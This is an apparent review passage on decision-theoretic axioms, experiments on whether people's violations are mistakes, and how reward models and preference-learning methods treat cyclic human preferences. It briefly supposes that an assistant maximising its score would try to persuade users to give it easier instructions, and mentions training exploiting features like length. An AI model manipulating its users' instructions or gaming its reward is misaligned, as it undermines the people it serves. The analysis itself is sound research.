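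Before the first draw, planning to take A gives her lottery C, and planning to take B gives her D. She prefers D, so she plans to take B. But if she survives the draw, she faces a choice between A and B, and she prefers A. She abandons her plan even though she has learnt only that she survived a draw she had already allowed for.

This can cost her money. Suppose she can arrange in advance, for a fee of 10, for someone else to take B on her behalf. She knows she would take A herself, so without the arrangement she faces C. If she prefers D to C by enough, she pays the fee. Yet she could have had D without paying by taking B herself when the time came. An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem, because the 75 per cent chance of nothing affects both plans equally.

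The argument for independence again needs three premises:

1. Before the draw, she values each plan only by the lottery it gives her.
2. After the draw, she values A and B as if she had never faced the earlier risk.
3. A rational person does not make a plan that she knows she will abandon, or pay to stop herself abandoning it.

The economist Mark Machina rejected the second premise in 1989. His example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright, which violates independence. The coin favours Abigail. Benjamin points out that their mother still prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat and asks for another toss, but his mother tells him that he has had his chance.

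In Machina's view, risks a person has already taken remain part of what she is choosing. After the draw, the woman with the gambles still sees B as the last part of lottery D and A as the last part of lottery C. She prefers D to C, so she takes B as planned and has no reason to pay the fee.

A defender of independence can answer that the mother cares about fairness, so Benjamin losing a fair toss is a different outcome from Benjamin being passed over. If we describe the outcomes that way, her preferences no longer break the axiom. The woman might also say that getting nothing after turning down a sure 3,000 is worse than getting nothing when both options were long shots. But if any feeling about a gamble can count as part of its outcome, we can redescribe every violation this way, and the axiom no longer rules anything out.

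Machina's view also needs a limit on which past risks count. The woman survived the traffic on her way to the experiment, and that risk presumably should not affect her choice. An assistant acting for her would have to know which earlier risks she still considers relevant.

The philosopher Edward McClennen gave a different reply in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He accepted that she might choose A if she had no earlier plan, but argued that having adopted a good plan gives her a reason to carry it out. A person who can keep to her plan gets D without paying the 10 that she would have to pay if she expected to give in. Critics object that, by the time she makes the choice, she prefers A and has nothing left to gain from B. McClennen's supporters reply that people who can keep to their plans do better overall.

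Both replies reject separability. Machina argues that the past changes what a person wants after the draw, while McClennen argues that her plan gives her a reason not to take the option she would otherwise prefer. The argument for independence therefore works only against someone who disregards the past and her earlier plans when she chooses. A designer could test for this by asking a person to choose before the draw and again after it.

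### Remembering the options you turned down

In the money pump for incomplete preferences, a person trades x⁺, the better-paid teaching job, for the nursing job y, and then trades y for the ordinary teaching job x.

This money pump is weaker than the one for cyclic preferences because nothing makes the person trade. When they have no preference between two jobs, they may take either. The argument therefore works only if rational preferences would not even permit such a loss.

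In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed the simple defence of never taking an option worse than one you have already turned down. A person who gives up x⁺ for y must then refuse x, because they prefer x⁺ to x. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Petersen developed this idea into a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

In a series of simple exchanges, Thornley's rule never makes someone refuse a job they prefer to their current one, as long as their strict preferences are transitive. If it did, they would already have turned down a third job that was better than the new offer and so, by transitivity, better than their current job. They can't have turned it down before taking their current job, because the rule would then have stopped them taking the current one. Nor would they have turned down a better job since then.

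If someone's preferences form a cycle, the same rule prevents the loss only by overriding one of those preferences. Once the person with Tversky's gambles has given up a for e, they must refuse d because they prefer a to d, even though they also prefer d to e. Remembering past options is therefore a better defence of gaps in preferences than of cycles.

The rule makes choices depend on the past. Two people can have the same preferences and the same job y, but the rule lets only one of them accept x, because the other once turned down x⁺. Gustafsson's principle of separability does not allow this difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the success of such rules counts against the principle, while a defender of separability can say that the rules avoid exploitation by giving up rationality.

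Thornley also claimed more generally that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else risk choosing a course of action that is worse than another available to them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows only that preferences satisfying the axioms have a utility function, not that anyone who breaks the axioms will lose money. Proving that requires additional premises about how the person chooses over time, and people can reasonably reject one of these, separability. However, someone who breaks the axioms and considers only the next trade can still lose money through a cycle.

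Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that rationality does not require completeness. They note that many decision theorists ask only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that someone could fill any gaps in them without breaking the other axioms. They also point out that for a large class of utility functions, no practical method of calculation can produce choices that satisfy the axioms. A person or machine with limited time may therefore do better with a rule that sometimes breaks them.

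### What people do when they see the conflict

If arguments about rationality do not settle whether a violation is a mistake, we can ask the people who break the axioms. Leonard Savage broke one when Allais put his gambles to him in Paris in 1952. On reflection, Savage changed his answers to fit the axiom and said he had corrected an error. Allais thought a reasonable person could keep the original answers.

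Slovic and Tversky tested this disagreement in 1974. They asked 29 people to choose between versions of Allais's gambles, with imaginary money. Each person then read an argument for the answers they had not given and chose again. The pattern of choices that breaks the axiom was still the most common.

A recent re-examination repeated the test with 147 people in Germany and paid them according to one of their choices, drawn at random. Those who had broken the axiom read Savage's argument for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Sixty people broke the axiom before reading the arguments, and 61 did afterwards. The total barely changed because 32 people began to follow the axiom while 33 stopped.

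At first, the Allais effect and its reverse were about equally common, but afterwards 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. Of the 87 people who read Allais's argument, 31 switched to that pattern and only 2 to the reverse. This imbalance would be unlikely if they were switching at random.

Savage's argument persuaded 53 per cent of its readers, compared with 36 per cent for Allais's. But half of the people it persuaded had started with the reverse pattern, which has no well-known argument in its favour. The experiment therefore does not show which argument is better, only that many people's answers depend on which one they have just read.

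In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had people first choose the rules they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly students in Ohio, saw each rule as a picture with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles. If a participant selected transitivity, for example, and chose black over grey and grey over white, their choice between black and white would automatically be black. If they did not select the rule, they would make that choice themselves. Either decision could determine their pay.

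Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, to detect people who would agree to anything. Eighty-three per cent of participants selected transitivity and the same share selected independence, while 11 per cent selected the opposite of transitivity and 14 per cent selected the opposite of independence.

The participants then chose between gambles that had produced violations in earlier experiments. Of those who had selected independence, 75 per cent broke it at least once. For transitivity, the figure was 43 per cent. Across the six axioms in the experiment, people who had selected a rule broke it about as often as people who had not.

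Finally, the participants saw each selected rule next to the choices that conflicted with it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, testing independence and its opposite.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, laboratory | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
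| Opposite of transitivity, laboratory | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the remaining cases, people did both or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule. Across all six axioms, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices in these conflicts as mistakes, but they do not conclude that violations are mistakes in general.

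The evidence that violations are mistakes is much stronger for transitivity than for independence. People often changed their choices to restore transitivity, and never to fit its opposite. Online, people were exactly as likely to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. Some of them may have been following whatever rule was on the screen. Online participants may also have paid less attention, which would make the two rates look more alike.

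In *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the experiment and reached a similar conclusion. They found evidence that people regard violations of transitivity as mistakes, but no such evidence for independence. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. Their new experiment, with 451 people, focused on another axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this axiom, someone who chooses p from three options should still choose it when one of the others is removed.

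### Violations that people intend

The result for transitivity may depend on the gambles and on how the experimenter presents the rules. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) discusses several criticisms of the Ohio design. Showing people absurd rules beside sensible ones may have made the sensible ones more attractive, and participants were not shown any reasons to reject the sensible ones. Nielsen and Rehbeck also let people revise their choices only if those choices conflicted with a rule they had selected.

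Herweg and colleagues removed the absurd rules and let everyone revise all their choices. They also used gambles that might tempt people to break an axiom in order to avoid regret. One pair depended on a random number from 1 to 100:

| Number | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1–18 | €0 | €9 |
| 19–38 | €30 | €9 |
| 39–80 | €9 | €0 |
| 81–100 | €0 | €30 |

The first gamble dominates the second, because both offer a 20 per cent chance of €30 and the first has a slightly higher chance of €9. However, if the number is above 80, someone who took the first gamble gets nothing and knows that they could have had €30. They might choose the second gamble to avoid that regret. In an earlier experiment with a similar pair, 42 per cent of 90 people chose the dominated gamble.

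Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the person endorsed the axiom and later changed their choices to satisfy it. They classed it as intentional if the person did not endorse the axiom and still broke it at the end. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom they tested, including transitivity, except the rule against choosing dominated gambles.

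These results show that people can break an axiom knowingly, even one as appealing as transitivity. They do not directly contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck's 2022 findings, because the two studies used different gambles and presented the rules differently. Herweg and colleagues also counted violations by people who had not selected the axiom at the start, whom Nielsen and Rehbeck left out. Their results do not settle the question for independence, because they tested only a related rule about replacing one shared payoff with another.

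People who revise their answers after seeing the rule and their choices together did not necessarily misreport their preferences the first time. The comparison may have given them a new preference, such as wanting to be consistent. Leaving a conflict unresolved is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect a considered view or tiredness. In a version of the Ohio experiment where people had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of following the rule, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

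### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from errors

Even with complete data on someone's choices, we could not work out from the data alone which ones are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general result of this kind in 2018. They separate what an agent wants, represented by a reward function R, from the procedure p by which the agent turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R), which many different pairs of p and R produce.

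Their best-known example compares a rational agent that maximises R with an anti-rational agent that values outcomes by −R and always chooses the option it values least. Suppose the rational agent gives 3,000 a utility of 0.85, 4,000 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. It chooses a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, because 0.85 is more than 0.80 × 1. The anti-rational agent values the sure 3,000 at −0.85 and the gamble at −0.80, so it also takes the sure 3,000, which it considers worse. The two agents make the same choice between every pair of lotteries, although they want opposite things.

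Simplicity hardly helps us choose between the explanations, because a description of the anti-rational agent needs only two more minus signs than a description of the rational one. Some absurd explanations are also very simple. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if a person buys ten apples and then two oranges, a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence explains the purchases perfectly, but we learn nothing from it about the person's taste in fruit.

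The same problem arises with the common ratio gambles. If someone chooses A and D, at least three explanations fit:

- They really prefer A and D, and neither choice is an error.
- They prefer A and C, and chose D by mistake.
- They prefer B and D, and chose A by mistake.

Repeating the questions helps only if we assume something about errors. The methods in earlier sections assume, for instance, that people choose the better option at least half the time, or that their errors average zero. These assumptions are reasonable for most people and rule out the anti-rational agent, but we do not derive them from the choices themselves.

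When someone says "that was a mistake", the statement is another piece of behaviour, and we have to assume that it reflects what they want. We usually do, with good reason, but the revision experiments show how much a person's answer depends on when we ask and what they have just read.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and mental effort. Errors should then be more common when a problem is hard or the person is in a hurry, so a learner can give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. They say this may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

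Assuming that slower decisions are more reliable can favour keeping a violation. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who dropped the independence axiom took an average of 41 seconds to make their first click on the revision screen, while those who changed their choices to fit the axiom took 28. A model that gave more weight to slower decisions would therefore give more weight to the people who rejected the axiom. But the slower participants may have been confused rather than thoughtful, so the assumption still needs independent support.

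### Consistent preferences can have any content

A designer who corrects the violations anyway must choose which preference to change, because the axioms rule out only the combination of preferring A to B and D to C. Switching the choice from D to C makes the person more cautious, and switching it from A to B makes them bolder. Both corrections satisfy independence, but they lead to different decisions in other situations.

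Andrews, an economist at MIT, makes the same point about AI systems and proposes testing language models on many artificial choice problems to measure how far their answers are from satisfying a set of axioms. Developers could use that distance as a penalty in training, without needing people to label the right answers. If the penalty for a set of choices reached zero, some objective would explain all the choices in the set.

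The objective could still be terrible. Andrews cites research by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models mostly satisfied the expected-utility axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals. Consistency does not show whether a model's goals are good, so Andrews recommends using these tests alongside other forms of evaluation and training.

The choice of axioms also needs justification. For example, some versions of expected utility theory rule out a preference for known over unknown probabilities, but Andrews notes that this preference may be desirable in a system that faces real uncertainty. A developer who penalised it would remove caution that people might want the system to have.

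### Looking for reasons instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI designers should not treat preferences as the basic thing to learn. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, which a comparison between two options leaves out. Machina's mother and a careless parent might both toss a coin for the treat, but only the mother does so because it is fair. Given her reason, a system can predict that she will refuse a second toss.

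One proposed model divides a decision into three steps. A person first evaluates the options by each value that matters to them, such as political freedom or material security. They then weigh these values against one another as far as they can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they choose based on whatever ranking results. A violation could come from any of these steps, and whether to correct it would depend on which one. Correction would help a person who misjudged how secure a job was, but a person who could not weigh freedom against security would have made no error to correct.

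Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system with a broad role should follow standards suited to that role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system, rather than its user's preferences. A general-purpose assistant would then aim to be a good assistant instead of maximising a score inferred from its user's choices. The standards would also give it some guidance when the user's preferences change or conflict.

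Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a use for incomplete preferences in the AI system itself. If an assistant's score depends on the instructions it receives, and it tries to maximise its total score over time, it has a reason to persuade the user to give it easier instructions. They suggest that the assistant should rank outcomes only when they involve the same instructions at the same times. It would still try to carry out each instruction well, but would have no preference about which instructions it received. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

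Standards for a role do not remove the original problem, though. People have to agree on the standards, and their judgements about what an assistant should do can be as inconsistent as their choices between gambles. A standard may also depend on the user's preferences. For example, a good financial adviser should respect a client's attitude to risk, but this does not settle what the adviser should do for a client who chooses both A and D.

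Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a single score can be appropriate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Choices between sums of money seem to be such a case, but they also provide most of the evidence against independence. A single utility function may therefore not fit people's choices even when they are willing to make trade-offs.

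## Learning a preference relation from human comparisons

Developers of language models usually fit a single score to people's choices, whether or not those choices are consistent. They show an annotator a prompt and two answers, and the annotator picks the better one. They use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer one score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

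A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Some newer methods therefore score pairs of answers, much as Fishburn's function scores pairs of gambles. Their value depends on how well they train a language model and on whether the cycles in the data reflect a person's preferences.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard method. The reward model gives answer y a score r(y), and the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952 converts scores into choice probabilities:

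ρ(y, y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. Because a language model computes r from the text, the reward model can also score answers that nobody has rated.

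The formula assumes more than transitivity. The odds that y beats y′ are e^(r(y) − r(y′)), so odds multiply along a chain. If a beats b 60 per cent of the time (odds of 1.5) and b beats c 70 per cent of the time (odds of 2.33), then a must beat c with odds of 3.5, or 78 per cent of the time.

The language model that developers want to improve is a policy. For each prompt it gives every possible answer a probability, so it amounts to a lottery over texts. Developers train it to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model they started with, π₀. The ideal result is

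π(y) ∝ π₀(y)e^(βr(y)),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. When β is large, even a small error in the scores can move a lot of probability. With β = 10, a lead of 0.4 makes an answer about 55 times more likely relative to its rival than it was at the start.

### What the formula makes of a cycle

Suppose annotators compare each pair of three answers equally often. They prefer a to b 60 per cent of the time, b to c 70 per cent and c to a 80 per cent. Halpern and colleagues show that, at the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. That average is 40 per cent for a, which wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with b and 20 per cent with c, and 55 per cent for both b and c.

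The reward model therefore gives b and c the same score, which is higher than a's. If b and c score 0, then σ(r(a)) must be 0.4, so a scores −0.41.

| Comparison | Annotators | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 40% |
| b over c | 70% | 50% |
| c over a | 80% | 60% |

Every predicted win rate is 20 percentage points too low. For a and b, this reverses the preference, since the fit predicts that a beats b 40 per cent of the time when the true rate is 60 per cent. More comparisons would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact win rates.

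If the starting model gives the three answers equal probability and β is large, the trained policy outputs b half the time, c half the time and a almost never. Annotators would prefer b to this policy's answer 60 per cent of the time.

Subtracting one half from the win rates gives margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These have the same proportions as the margins between the three restaurants, so the maximal lottery is also the same, with probability 1/3 on a, 1/2 on b and 1/6 on c. It wins half its comparisons against each answer. It gives a twice as often as c, whereas a policy that maximizes the learned reward never gives a.

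Ranking options by their average win rate is an old voting method called the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours answers many people find acceptable over divisive ones, while its critics say it rewards blandness.

The reward model and the maximal lottery can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose a beats b and c 55 per cent of the time each, and b beats c 95 per cent of the time. The average win rate is 55 per cent for a and 70 per cent for b, so the reward model ranks b first, although most annotators prefer a to b. The maximal lottery puts probability 1 on a. The reward model's ranking of a and b depends on whether c is included. A defender of the Borda count can still call b a sensible compromise, since nearly half the annotators prefer it to a and almost all prefer it to c.

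Which answer scores highest can even depend on how often the same answer appears in different words, and such repetition is common when a language model writes the candidates. In the cycle, any of the three answers can come first. If the pool contains two versions of a, c scores highest because it does well against a. With two versions of c, b scores highest, and with five versions of b, a does. Each answer's total probability under the maximal lottery stays the same in every case, because versions of one answer tie with each other and have the same margins over everything else.

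Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. If the majority preferences among three answers form a cycle, each answer then wins one comparison and loses one, so all three get the same score and training has no effect.

### General preference models

The obvious remedy is a model that reads two answers together and predicts which will win. It can represent any cycle, but it has to run once for every pair, which means 4,950 times for 100 answers. Yifan Zhang and colleagues published a cheaper design in 2025, the general preference model, which runs once per answer. It turns each answer y into a vector v(y), a list of numbers, and compares two answers by

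s(y, y′) = v(y)ᵀWv(y′), with ρ(y, y′) = σ(s(y, y′)).

The matrix W is skew-symmetric, meaning that exchanging its rows and columns reverses its sign. Exchanging the answers therefore reverses the sign of s. With two numbers per answer, the comparison is

s(y, y′) = v₂v₁′ − v₁v₂′.

Two numbers per gamble are enough to reproduce the cycle above. Let a be (−1, 0.41), b be (1, 0) and c be (−1.33, −0.85). Then s(a, b) = 0.41 × 1 − (−1) × 0 = 0.41, which gives a win rate of 60 per cent for a over b. The same calculation gives 70 per cent for b over c and 80 per cent for c over a.

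Designers usually fix the length of every vector at 1. If each vector has two numbers, each answer is a point on a circle and beats any answer less than half a turn behind it. Three evenly spaced points form a cycle, but no fourth point can beat all three, because the points it beats all lie within half a circle, where no cycle is possible. Such a model therefore cannot represent three mediocre answers that form a cycle and one excellent answer that beats them all.

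Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer vectors only partly solve this problem. Vectors of four numbers can represent some cycles together with an answer that beats every member. For any fixed length, though, there are more complicated cycles that cannot be represented together with such an answer.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A general preference model has the same form as Fishburn's function, but it is bilinear in the vectors that represent two texts rather than in the probabilities of two lotteries. To train a policy, developers also need a way to compare lotteries over texts.

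Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which they first circulated in 2023, supplied one. They define ρ(π, π′) as the average win rate when policy π writes one answer and policy π′ independently writes the other. Training becomes a game in which one player picks π to raise this number and the other picks π′ to lower it. To see the connection with Fishburn, subtract one half:

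φ(π, π′) = ρ(π, π′) − 1/2 = Σ π(y)π′(y′)[ρ(y, y′) − 1/2].

The win rate minus one half changes sign when the policies are exchanged, because ρ(y′, y) = 1 − ρ(y, y′). It is also linear in each policy's probabilities, so it is an SSB function. An equilibrium policy of the game is therefore a maximal lottery over texts, meaning that no other policy beats it more than half the time.

Munos and colleagues compare the equilibrium with a reward model in an example with three groups of people and three answers. The first group prefers y₂ to y₁, the second y₁ to y₃ and the third y₃ to y₂, and each group is indifferent between the other pairs. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, the reward model ranks y₁ first, and a policy that maximises the score produces only y₁. If the first group is slightly larger, the policy produces only y₂. The equilibrium gives each answer a probability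 close to one third, and these probabilities change smoothly with the sizes of the groups.

They consider the equilibrium better aligned with a diverse population, but it does not give each group its preferred answer. People in the first group still get y₁ about a third of the time, and they would do better with a system that asked them what they wanted.

A language model has too many possible answers to list them all and solve the game directly, so training approximates the equilibrium by repeated play. The model and an opponent each write an answer, the preference model compares them, and training makes winning answers more likely. If the opponent is a copy of the current model, training can cycle through the same policies. In the example with three answers, a policy that mostly writes c shifts towards b, which beats c, then towards a, which beats b, and then back to c, which beats a.

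Munos and colleagues therefore train the model against a blend of its current and starting versions, and penalise it for drifting from the starting version. They prove that this method converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game when the policy can set the probability of each answer separately. This equilibrium is no further from the starting model than the maximal lottery is, by the penalty's measure of distance.

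Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarisation, with another language model as judge. Their best version beat a conventional reward-model system in 60 per cent of comparisons. They do not claim that this shows an advantage, because the two systems used different learned preference models, which may have differed in quality.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

Preferences that contain a cycle usually also contain a ranking. If we know the margin for every pair, we can split the margins uniquely into a part given by differences between the answers' scores and a part made up only of cycles. Each answer's score is the sum of its margins over the other answers, divided by the number of answers.

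In the example, this gives −0.067 for a and 0.033 for both b and c. In the ranking part, b and c are therefore level, and each beats a by 10 points. In the cyclic part, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all by 20 points. For a against b, the 10-point deficit in the ranking part and the 20-point lead in the cyclic part add up to the observed 10-point lead. The Bradley–Terry fit keeps only the ranking part, so all its predictions were 20 points out.

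The split depends on the scale. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, split the log odds and estimate how uncertain each part is. On that scale, c scores slightly higher than b in the example (0.18 against 0.15), although the Bradley–Terry fit scores them equally. Okahara et al. point out that a Bradley–Terry fit to wins and losses does not in general recover the ranking part of the log odds.

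Huang and colleagues build the split into a preference model for texts:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀWv(y′).

In the hybrid model, an excellent answer can beat every member of a cycle, because a high enough r outweighs the cyclic term. A test of this used constructed preferences over four answers, in which three formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. The models first learned which answer was best, then learned the cycle. The first stage alone gives 75 per cent accuracy, because it settles three of the six pairs and guessing gets half of the rest. The hybrid model completed this stage faster than a general preference model with four numbers per answer and finished with higher accuracy.

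The gains were smaller on RewardBench 2, a standard test in which a reward model picks the best of four answers. The table gives the percentage correct for each kind of model in its standard design. For the general preference model and the hybrid, it gives the better result from two vector lengths.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
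| General preference model | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Hybrid | 57.63 | 70.95 |

Some design choices matter as much as the gain itself. For example, a larger version of the hybrid on Llama scored 71.25 without the fixed vector length, more than any version with it. The test is also poorly suited to studying cyclic preferences because it covers topics such as mathematics and factual accuracy, where some answers are simply wrong.

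Huang and colleagues also trained language models by self-play with the hybrid. Training begins with extra weight on the ranking part and gradually restores the cyclic part to its normal weight. With a preference model built on Gemma, the trained model won 46.8 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. Models trained by ordinary self-play won 40.9 per cent with a Bradley–Terry model and 42.1 per cent with a general preference model. GPT models judged the responses in these tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another set of prompts, the gradual schedule accounted for 1.75 points of the final 44.75 per cent.

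The size of the cyclic term does not show how cyclic human preferences are. Unless the vectors average to zero, the term also contains a ranking, because the average vector m gives every answer y an ordinary score, v(y)ᵀWm. In one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues accept that their cyclic term may have captured part of the ranking.

### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

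*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. It uses a general preference model that represents each answer as three pairs of numbers, and each pair gives its own comparison between answers. The language model writes eight answers to each prompt. For each of the three comparisons, the method averages each answer's results against the other seven and rescales the averages to a common spread. It then adds each answer's three rescaled averages, with weights that depend on the prompt.

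A monitor is meant to stop the language model from exploiting a single feature, such as length. When one comparison accounts for more of the variation than it did at the start, the monitor lowers that comparison's weight and increases the penalty for drifting.

The experiments started from Llama 3 8B and used AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. After a correction for length, the new method won 56.51 per cent of comparisons, and a similar method with a Bradley–Terry reward won 41.92 per cent. Without the correction, they won 48.33 and 40.51 per cent, and an earlier method with a smaller general preference model won 48.25 per cent. The new method's advantage over that earlier method therefore comes from writing much shorter answers of the same apparent quality.

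It is hard to attribute any of this gain to the model's ability to represent cycles. In two earlier training methods, the same kind of preference model did worse than Bradley–Terry after the length correction, with 39.45 against 42.55 per cent in one and 38.98 against 40.37 in the other. The gain came from how Umer and colleagues used the model. Using one comparison instead of three gave only 44.21 per cent, rescaling the three together instead of separately lowered the result by about 4 points, and switching off the monitor lowered it by 3.67. Three ordinary scores, each rescaled separately, might do just as well, and they would rule out cycles on each feature. A test against such a system would show whether the ability to represent cycles helps.

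### Searching for a preference model's mistakes

A preference model that can represent cycles can still be wrong about which answer people prefer, and training will exploit its mistakes. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) make use of this in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* They train language models to look for the mistakes, so that people can label the comparisons that the preference model is likely to get wrong.

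Researchers cannot know during training where a preference model is wrong, so one approach is to train five models on different data and look for comparisons on which they disagree. Two language models take turns in what economists call a Stackelberg game. The leader writes an answer, then the follower reads it and writes another that makes the five models disagree as much as possible about which answer is better. The leader's goal is to write answers for which the follower cannot create this disagreement.

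Disagreement among the five models was a useful sign of error. Formenti and colleagues sorted comparisons by how much the models disagreed, and compared the models' average verdict with that of a language model standing in for people, as no human took part. The verdicts matched on 92.0 per cent of comparisons in the tenth with the least disagreement and 59.4 per cent in the tenth with the most.

They then set a threshold that a tenth of the untrained models' comparisons exceeded. Of all the trained pair's comparisons, 9.6 per cent exceeded it and were wrong, compared with 4.4 per cent of the untrained pair's. However, the trained pair had a lower overall error rate, at 19.4 per cent against 34.3 per cent.

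About 30 per cent of the trained pair's flagged comparisons were errors. For the untrained pair, the figure works out at roughly 44 per cent, since about 10 per cent of all its comparisons were flagged and 4.4 per cent were both flagged and wrong. If text is cheap and human labels are expensive, a developer might find more errors per label by generating more text with the untrained models and checking only the comparisons with the most disagreement. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the errors makes the preference model more reliable.

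### Annotators compare texts, not lotteries

Fishburn's theory starts from a person's preferences between lotteries, but annotators see only finished texts. Nash learning defines the preference between two policies as the average win rate between their texts. Comparisons of texts therefore cannot test whether people's preferences between policies are bilinear.

This matters when policies differ in risk. Suppose one medical assistant always gives a good answer, while another gives an excellent answer 80 per cent of the time and a dangerous one otherwise. Annotators prefer the excellent answer to the good one 90 per cent of the time, and always prefer the good one to the dangerous one. The risky assistant then wins 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of comparisons, so the method counts it as clearly better, even though a patient who knew the odds could reasonably choose the safer one.

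A win rate measures how often people prefer an answer, not how strongly. A dangerous answer loses every comparison with a good one, but a harmless, useless answer may too. A reward model has the same weakness, because the gap between two scores also depends on how often annotators agree.

The comparisons do not determine which SSB function to use. A developer could average the log odds, s(y, y′), instead of the win rates. Both functions agree with the majority on every pair of texts, but their maximal lotteries differ. Suppose a beats b 55 per cent of the time, b beats c 60 per cent and c beats a 99 per cent. The maximal lottery gives b a probability of 77 per cent if we use win rates and 88 per cent if we use log odds. To choose between the two functions, we would have to ask people about lotteries, as in the restaurant example.

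The average win rate is the chance that a random annotator picks the first policy's answer when two policies each write one. A developer who wants to win such contests has good reason to maximise it. But someone who relies on one assistant every day may care a great deal about its worst answers.

### Whose cycles are they?

These methods usually estimate choice probabilities by pooling many annotators' answers, so the probabilities can form a cycle even if no annotator's preferences do, as in Munos and colleagues' example with three groups. Formenti and colleagues argue that ρ(y, y′) should instead be one decision-maker's probability of preferring y to y′, but these probabilities can form a cycle in the same way if that person's ranking changes.

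The triangle inequality from the section on transitivity limits such cycles, because the three win rates produced by a mixture of rankings cannot add up to more than 2. The figures of 60, 70 and 80 per cent add up to 2.1, so disagreement alone could not explain them if the same people compared all three pairs without error. In training data, different people often label different pairs and all of them make mistakes, so a sum above 2 would be only weak evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences.

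Cycles in the raw labels are even weaker evidence against a reward model. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If a beats b 70 per cent of the time and b beats c equally often, then a beats c 84 per cent of the time. With one label per pair, the three labels form a cycle 15 per cent of the time, even though a reward model describes these annotators perfectly.

There is little evidence on how often people have cyclic preferences when they compare texts. Huang and colleagues claim that human preferences are often cyclic, citing Tversky's experiment with gambles among other work, but they constructed the cycles in their own test. The real-world data in Okahara and colleagues' study are about dominance among animals. The rates of 15 to 21 per cent in the section on transitivity come from lotteries especially likely to produce cycles. Developers therefore can't use these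 results to estimate how often raters of texts will have cyclic preferences.

Even a very large dataset may not reveal cyclic preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions, and uses them to study AI judges, including whether the judges' verdicts are transitive. Its largest source takes preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, counting comment A as better than comment B if A appeared later and still got a higher score. This rule can never produce a cycle, because a cycle would require a comment to be later than itself. These labels therefore cannot reveal cyclic preferences among the voters.

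To measure a cycle rate, researchers would have to ask the same annotators to compare three answers to one prompt in all three pairs, then repeat the comparisons. The repeated judgments would show how often each person errs, as they do in Birnbaum's experiments with gambles. Many training sets have only two answers per prompt, so they cannot contain a cycle.

### Repairing the labels

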